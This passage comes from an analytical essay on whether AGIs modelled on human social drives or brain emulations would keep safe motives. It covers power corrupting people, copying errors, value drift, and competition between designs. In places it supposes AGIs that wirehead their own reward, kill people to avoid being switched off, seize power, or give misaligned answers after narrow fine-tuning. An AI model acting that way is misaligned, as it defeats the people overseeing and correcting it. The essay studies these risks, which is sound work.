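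Individual findings in this field have not always held up either. *When those who know do share* (2019) tested whether power makes people withhold useful information from their group. The correlation fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns readers to check any paper connected with Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who fabricated data. One such paper reports that powerful people condemn cheating in others more strongly and cheat more themselves. Its lead author says an investigating committee cleared the paper.

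The people in these experiments had far less power than the kind at issue here. The leaders in the first Swiss study controlled roughly the price of a lunch for about 15 minutes, watched by researchers who could have stopped the experiment. None of them could imprison a follower or rewrite the rules, and afterwards they went back to being students. The experiments show that fairly small changes in circumstances can lead ordinary people to depart from standards they had just endorsed, but they cannot show how far someone with control over everybody would depart from them, or whether the effect would level off.

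### Corrupted rulers and corrupt candidates

History has examples of much greater power, but rulers are not a random sample of humanity, because ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to seek power and to get it. Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random because, they point out, researchers who study real leaders can easily mistake this selection for an effect of power itself.

If tyranny is mostly explained by ruthless people being more likely to gain power, an AGI modelled on an ordinary person should do better than the average dictator. Modelling it on a kinder person will help less if power itself corrupts. Many rulers are also cruel because they fear losing their position to rivals, and an AGI that nobody could overthrow would have less reason for purges. But it might behave badly before it became that strong, and companies competing to build the most effective AGI could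 also select for ambition.

Herd and colleagues were much more optimistic in 2018. They wrote that most humans are "(arguably) benevolent enough" that, with nearly unlimited power and productive capacity, they would probably make other people much better off materially and prevent disasters such as nuclear war. This view has some merit, because kindness cost players money in the money games, whereas someone with nearly unlimited resources could feed the world and hardly notice the expense. Many people who would not give away half their salary would gladly end malaria if they only had to press a button.

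But their claim covers only material well-being, which a ruler can provide while ignoring what people want. "Most" is also a low standard for a single decision that nobody can reverse. If nine in ten people would rule well, an all-powerful AGI modeled on a randomly chosen person would carry a 10% chance of disaster, and running a million copies would not reduce that risk. Designers could choose a better model than a random person, but they would have to do so without ever having seen anyone hold such power.

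### Leaving out the faults

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Why Does Power Corrupt?" gives some support to Sotala and Yampolskiy's hope that engineers could design out such faults. It treats corruption as an evolved trait. An ancestor who sincerely promised to rule better than the old chief might gain followers, and might leave more descendants if he then used the position to benefit himself and his relatives. Evolution could therefore favour people who sincerely seek reform but exploit power once they have it, without having planned to. A designed mind has no such ancestors, so it need not have the trait.

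Designers could most easily leave corruption out of a human-like AGI if it comes from a separate mechanism. But powerful people may misbehave simply because they keep their ordinary self-interest and lose their fear of punishment. In that case, designers would have nothing specific to remove, and an AGI that learns from reward could discover for itself the advantages of exploiting the weak. The research on power does not settle which explanation is right, although the importance of emotion in the 2025 meta-analysis hints at something an engineer could adjust.

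The drives Byrnes would leave out include two he names in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*: a "Schadenfreude Reward", which makes it pleasant to see enemies suffer, and a "Provocation Reward", which makes people want to pick fights with them. An AGI without them would have less reason to be deliberately cruel, but a lot of abuse requires no malice, as when a landlord evicts a family without enjoying it.

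Removing a drive could also have side effects. Berg suspects that picking out only the good mechanisms is too simple, because an AGI that truly loves its neighbour may also have to be capable of hating the neighbour's killer. Byrnes himself cautions that even an AGI with the same drives as humans may not behave like them, and an edited set of drives is even further from anything people have experience with.

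Approval Reward, which Byrnes wants to keep, also carries a danger. Many people want prestige, and a superintelligence that wanted human admiration badly enough could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then modify their brains so that they could adore it even more. The designers cannot simply delete the wish for approval, because the AGI is supposed to develop its pride and its respect for norms from that wish.

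### Pride when nobody can object

Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether a power imbalance would destroy these motives, and he presents the question as a debate between an inner pessimist and an inner optimist. The pessimist uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and this deters him because getting caught is at least faintly possible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could ever detect, so it might never imagine getting caught. On this view, the internal cost of 15 is just another form of the penalty, and it falls to zero as the chance of getting caught does.

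The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride in one's own virtues, which does not depend on changing anybody's mind. The pessimist accepts that this can work for a while, but thinks people need to experience real approval and disgrace occasionally to sustain that pride. People's judgment and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist then cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power as Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990 and, in the optimist's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble". The example shows that long rule does not ruin everyone. It is weaker evidence about unchecked power because, as the optimist acknowledges, Lee's power was not absolute. He led a small country that depended on trade and foreign investment, and he had to win elections. His government also detained opponents without trial, so people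 disagree about how well he used his power. And a single example chosen because it turned out well is not evidence of how often that happens.

The optimist has a better argument, which is that even if humans do need occasional reminders from other people, some mechanism must create that need, and an AGI's designers might be able to change it. The pessimist doubts that the mechanism can be adjusted in this way. Nobody can settle the disagreement yet because nobody knows how the mechanism works. A commenter on Berg's post suggested getting some evidence by training agents with very different amounts of computing power alongside each other and seeing how stable their helpful behaviour is. It would be useful to find out early if the behaviour is unstable, although stable behaviour would not prove that a superintelligence is safe.

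### How much to expect of a human-like machine

Seth Herd, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on neuromorphic AGI that made the benevolence claim, has since become more pessimistic. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he says he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he only half accepted at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. He explains in the comments that he no longer relies on the paper's approach because an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, which are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, he adds, humans are not well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AGI would not share.

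More neuroscience could answer his first reason but not his second, which is the power objection in a broader form. Herd adds that people do terrible things even within society. He attributes genocide and slavery to psychopathy, convenient false beliefs and self-interest, along with ordinary people's fear that their families will suffer if they stop going along with their peers. This complicates the objection a little, because it means that other people's disapproval sometimes enforces atrocities. An AGI indifferent to human pressure would be free of this harmful influence as well as the good ones.

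Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks more generally that a universally aligned and trustworthy AGI is no more realistic than a universally aligned and trustworthy human being. The abilities that make an AGI useful, such as autonomy and creativity, also enable it to deceive and disobey. He therefore proposes the more modest goal of behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, roughly what people expect from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

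This is a sensible standard for a colleague, whose lapses usually do limited damage, but it is much less reassuring for a very powerful machine. If an AGI made a million important decisions a day and 99.9% of them were acceptable, a thousand would still be unacceptable, and one of those might be irreversible. Minai recognises the problem. He writes that humans may be no more able to constrain the attitudes of much more intelligent AGIs than chimpanzees are to constrain those of humans.

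He also expects millions or billions of separate AGIs, so each could again have equals. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered a society of AGIs that police one another and thought it might stop a single AGI from going wrong. It would not help if most of the AGIs had the same flaw, or if they united against humans. Every AGI built with a flawed reward function would share that flaw, and AGIs with the same drives might be poor at noticing it in each other.

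## Whether copied motives survive errors, learning and self-modification

The fourth premise can fail in two ways. The designers of a human-like AGI could make mistakes in copying human drives into its reward function, and if motives are brittle, even a small mistake would produce very different values. Motives that were copied accurately could also drift as the AGI learns or rewrites itself. Better neuroscience would make copying errors rarer, but it would not by itself prevent drift.

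### Small errors in the copy

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that copied values would stay safe, citing small departures from the human design and minor brain injuries among their reasons. Upgrades could cause similar problems in designs such as LIDA, a brain-inspired architecture in which small specialised processes form coalitions and compete for the system's attention. Some of these processes detect morally relevant features of a situation. Good behaviour depends on the right coalition winning every time, which is very hard to ensure after a drastic upgrade.

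Ordinary brains also differ a great deal, though, and most people still care about somebody. How much harm an error does depends partly on what the AGI does with its values. Suppose people care equally about comfort and freedom, but a slightly faulty copy gives comfort a weight of 51 and freedom 49. If each unit of resources adds as much value as the one before, the AGI scores highest by spending everything on comfort, and freedom disappears. If the returns diminish logarithmically, the best split is 51% to 49%, and hardly anyone would notice the error. But if the copy leaves out freedom, freedom gets nothing in either case.

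*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats the complexity and inconsistency of biological values as a source of robustness, because competing concerns hold extreme solutions in check. This is a reasonable reply to worries about small, scattered errors, but it helps less with systematic ones. If an AGI misreads people's feelings, for example, its sympathy, pride and sense of local norms could all go wrong together.

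### An easy safety argument and a hard one

Byrnes describes two ways to argue that a social-instinct AGI would be safe. The easy argument requires an AGI that is within the human range in every respect, so that everything people know about human behaviour also applies to it. The hard argument requires a theory of exactly how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions. Designers could use it to choose drives and experiences that lead to a character they like. Byrnes says this theory would fill a textbook that nobody has written yet.

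Byrnes thinks only the hard argument is available, because an AGI will almost certainly be outside the human range in some way. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its copy of the human drives will probably be incomplete too, and he suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that explains 80% of human social behaviour. Programmers could also give an AGI ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human skull, and he does not know how that would affect its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it that far.

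An incomplete copy of human motives is especially worrying because researchers would probably find the circuits behind everyday behaviour first. The missing circuits might matter mainly in unusual situations, which an AGI would face all the time. Deliberate improvements, such as removing spite, also take the AGI outside the human range. Byrnes hopes tests in a closed environment and inspection of the AGI's internals would give more evidence, but he doubts these would be enough without the theory.

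An emulation comes closest to meeting the conditions of the easy argument because it would start with a real person's drives and memories. But it would have no biological body and might think much faster than any human ever has.

### How exact safe motives have to be

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives reasons why an AI's motives can be somewhat wrong and still be safe. It concerns AIs built with current machine learning, and it calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts. A machine obsessed with paperclips would count, as long as it understood paperclips the way people do. The essay therefore helps with the question of copying errors, but it does not address whether human motives are good enough to copy.

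Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them as hard as it could. But that is a problem for an AI that pursues its own vision of the long-term future and accepts no correction. He would rather build one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI checks whether an action involves, say, lying, and rejects it if so. Carlsmith compares this to an image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat, which can still sort ordinary photographs well. A search for the most cat-like image possible is more likely to expose the oddity.

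He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. This AI is not necessarily dangerous, because the two concepts may agree in every situation where it could do serious harm. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about a strange hypothetical lie and still both be trustworthy.

Carlsmith sees two main difficulties. An AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its rules happen to permit, or it might give the rules too little weight and break them when the stakes are high. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, where people can still restrict the AIs' opportunities to go rogue. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives might work, but it seems extremely dangerous to him.

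Carlsmith's distinction suggests that designers should probably worry more about errors in copying sympathy than in copying pride. In Byrnes's scheme, pride in honesty works roughly like Carlsmith's filter, so a slightly odd version might be tolerable. But Sympathy Reward produces a desire for an outcome, and a powerful AGI could push a slightly odd idea of happiness very far.

Experiments on language models show that a narrow change can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In a follow-up published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some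 cases. These results are only an analogy for brain-like designs, because the training altered a model of human text, not a set of innate drives.

### Four ways for goals to change

Even a perfect copy has to keep learning. In a 2018 chapter, Herd and colleagues describe four ways an agent's effective goals can change.

The simplest threat to copied motives is motivation drift, a change in what the agent wants. People learn to like mushrooms, switch political preferences, or go from hating drugs to using them and back. These changes come from the same learning process that turns a child's pleasure in her friends' happiness into compassion. That process can also lead someone to care passionately about stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. The obvious remedy is to make the AGI's goals permanent and have it work out from scratch each time which action serves them best.

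An agent's goals can stay fixed but apply differently as its understanding of the world changes, a problem called representation drift. A person who comes to see cows as pets might start protecting them. An AGI built to make diamonds might define a diamond by its arrangement of carbon atoms, then learn about quarks and no longer know what counts as one. Human happiness is much harder to define than a diamond, so an AGI told to promote it could decide, as it learned more, that the best way was to force heroin on people.

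Herd and colleagues think people cope with such changes because their values spread. A Christian may begin helping the poor because she wants to obey God, but after years, helping feels worthwhile in itself. If she loses her faith, she keeps helping and finds another justification. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has proposed a similar protection for machines, in which so many concepts carry value that a change in one cannot move the whole system far.

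Losing faith in God may be too easy a test of whether values survive a change in worldview. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who points out that a world of people and matter without God is not very different from one with God. A world made only of microscopic particles is much stranger, and an AGI might arrive at a view of the world that is stranger still. People's ability to keep their values after a religious crisis is therefore weak evidence that an AGI could keep its values after a much larger crisis.

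The other two kinds of change are deliberate. One is motivation hacking, which means rewriting one's own motives so that they are easier to satisfy. Herd and colleagues imagine a brain implant that provides constant ecstasy without the usual drawbacks of drugs, pausing long enough for its owner to eat. Suppose an AGI can either cure 1,000 patients and earn 1,000 points of reward, or rewire itself, cure nobody and earn a million. It will rewire itself if it chooses the plan with the most total future reward, but cure the patients if it judges each plan's predicted effects on the world by its current goals. An AGI that chose ecstasy would still be dangerous, since it might kill everyone to prevent anyone from switching it off.

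In representation hacking, an AGI keeps its motives but makes the world appear to satisfy them. An AGI that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them rather than look after real ones. Herd and colleagues take the popularity of video games as weak evidence that this tempts people too. A social-instinct AGI could likewise replace real friends with simulated ones, especially if the simulated friends were always happy and approved of it.

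| Kind of change | Human-like goals that spread by association | Fixed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Likely | Eliminated |
| Representation drift | Much less severe | Possibly catastrophic |
| Motivation hacking | Serious risk | Lower risk if the AGI judges plans by their effects on the world |
| Representation hacking | Serious risk | Lower risk if simulations cannot satisfy the goals |

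The protections in the right-hand column take a lot of computation. Predicting the full consequences of every possible line of thought could be hopelessly slow, and people apparently reason this way for only some of their decisions. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the AGI chooses its thoughts by quick learned associations but evaluates actions, such as editing its own motives, by their predicted effects. That would suit a social-instinct AGI fairly well because it protects against hasty self-editing, but the AGI's values could still drift through ordinary learning.

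### An AGI that questions its own values

An AGI that wanted to keep its goals might be unable to guarantee that an improved version of itself would share them. *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (Jilk, 2017) bases this claim on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An AGI might prove something about one particular upgrade, but it would also have to trust whatever checked the proof. Formal proof is even harder for systems that learn from noisy measurements. For instance, if an AGI adds a large block of artificial neurons to its own network, it cannot know the right starting strengths for the new connections.

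The AGI must therefore either stop improving itself or accept some risk to its purposes. Jilk argues that it would then have to decide which purposes matter most, that it could not settle this from the purposes themselves, and that it would end up questioning its values much as people do. He thinks this applies to any AI capable of sustained self-improvement, neuromorphic or not, and finds "some comfort" in it, because an AI that weighs its values is less likely to pursue a single goal obsessively.

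The second step of this argument is doubtful. A father who values both honesty and his daughter's life already knows which he would give up first, and an AGI's purposes could contain a similar ranking. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) leaves open whether a superintelligence would revise its goals after reflecting on them, and suggests that the answer may depend on design choices. Reflection might correct an AGI's bad motives, but it could also lead an AGI that already cares about people to stop caring.

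If his plan works at all, Byrnes expects the AGI to want to keep its motives when it modifies itself or builds a successor. He adds that he has not thought about this very carefully.

### Virtues under slow pressure

Byrnes has thought more about the worry that an AGI's desire for more pleasure in the world would slowly erode its respect for people's wishes. His inner optimist had answered that the AGI could use foresight to prevent this. His inner pessimist replies that the erosion could happen without anyone intending it, just as human culture has drifted for centuries under local incentives with hardly any planning. The optimist answers that no one is in charge of culture, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead.

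The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, since virtues were supposed to make the AGI safe because they concern how it acts now, but the optimist now says they also involve steering the distant future. The optimist suggests that an AGI could think of its life as a story and take pride both in cooperating today and in helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist points out that these aims will sometimes conflict, and the optimist admits that nothing guarantees the right balance. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not unsolvable in principle but could easily cause failure in practice.

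Foresight helps only if the AGI compares its future norms with the right starting point. Suppose its norms shift by 2 points a year and it objects to any change of more than 5 points. If it compares its norms only with the previous year's, it never objects, even though they have moved 40 points after 20 years. It would object in the third year if it compared them with its original norms, but only because it treats those norms as a standard that later learning may not change very much.

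Byrnes describes a "value drift dilemma". If designers do not lock in any values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they cannot predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock values in, they prevent moral growth, and the AGI may break when the world changes. He describes a related dilemma about training an AGI's gut reactions with labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. If the training never stops, new technology eventually creates cases where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, the old lessons gradually lose their meaning as the AGI's understanding changes.

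Byrnes finds all of these options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards leaving values open and letting the training continue. He argues that humanity already lives this way and that an AGI could use its foresight to preserve what it cares about. He also wants the first such AGI to mainly study the situation and give people honest advice, which would postpone some of the upheaval. Even then, philosophical thinking alone might transform the AGI's view of the world.

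The comparison with humanity is only partly reassuring. When one person's values drift and become terrible, billions of other people usually keep theirs and can act as a check, but a single dominant AGI would have no similar check on it.

### Emulations and their copies

An emulation faces some of these problems in a different form. The first is making an accurate copy. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Byrnes adds that even with a good scan, it would be slow and difficult to get an emulation running without dangerous long-term changes to its personality.

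Once an emulation is running, anyone with access can copy it, so the mix of values in a population of emulations can change even if no individual's values do. Suppose only one of 100 emulations is willing to be copied. If it is copied until its number has doubled ten times, and the other 99 are not copied, its copies make up 1,024 of 1,123 emulations, or 91%. Robin Hanson argued that employers would copy good workers in roughly this way. Most emulations would then accept copying, and would not mind deletion as long as another copy survived.

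Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, described pressures that favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could be very capable and well coordinated, which he thought might increase the risk of its overriding human values. Its members might be entirely loyal and kind to one another, but that would not protect people outside the group. Selection of this kind could begin with a perfectly faithful copy of a decent person.

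Emulations would also be vulnerable to theft. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over an emulation's hardware and replaces the emulation with a mind loyal to the attacker, possibly without anyone noticing. They also see some reason for optimism, since emulations could test changes on copies of themselves and go back to the original if something went wrong. This would catch obvious damage, but a subtle change in values might pass the test, particularly if the altered copy seemed cleverer and more productive.

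In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that emulation may help people build safe AI, though it is not a stable resting point. This is a more modest hope than keeping human motives intact forever, because the emulations need to stay trustworthy only until the safe AI is built.

### Competition from less human designs

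Human-like AGIs could keep their motives and still be outcompeted by AGIs that never had human motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs that are easier to modify may become more powerful, and close copies of the human brain may be hard to modify. Yudkowsky compares building AGI from basic principles to building a Boeing 747, which is much easier than enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human minds evolved for an environment very unlike a computer, so emulations could stay competitive only by becoming very different from humans.

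Copying the human mind may still be easier than designing a safe one from scratch, just as someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Herd and colleagues thought a neuromorphic AGI might arrive much sooner than one built on logic and fixed goals. Emulations that arrived first might also control later AGIs for a while. But a head start matters less if the copied design soon reaches its limits, or if rivals can copy its learning system and leave out its social drives.

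Raising an AGI among people would take time too. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a person, which would compress 20 years of experience into about a week. If its training also required 3,000 hours of live conversation in sequence, the conversation alone would take 125 days. Developers could shorten this by having several copies talk to different people at once and then merging what they learned, or by relying mostly on videos. Unless they did, a team that skipped the conversation would have a large advantage.

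Competition could also change the human-like designs. Byrnes expects pressure to replace "joyous, generous" social-instinct AGIs with selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones. In the scenario he plans for, other groups build their own brain-like AGIs within a year or two of the first, possibly within months. The first team would have only that long to find a way to protect the world from a rival's ruthless AGI, even if its own AGI were kind.
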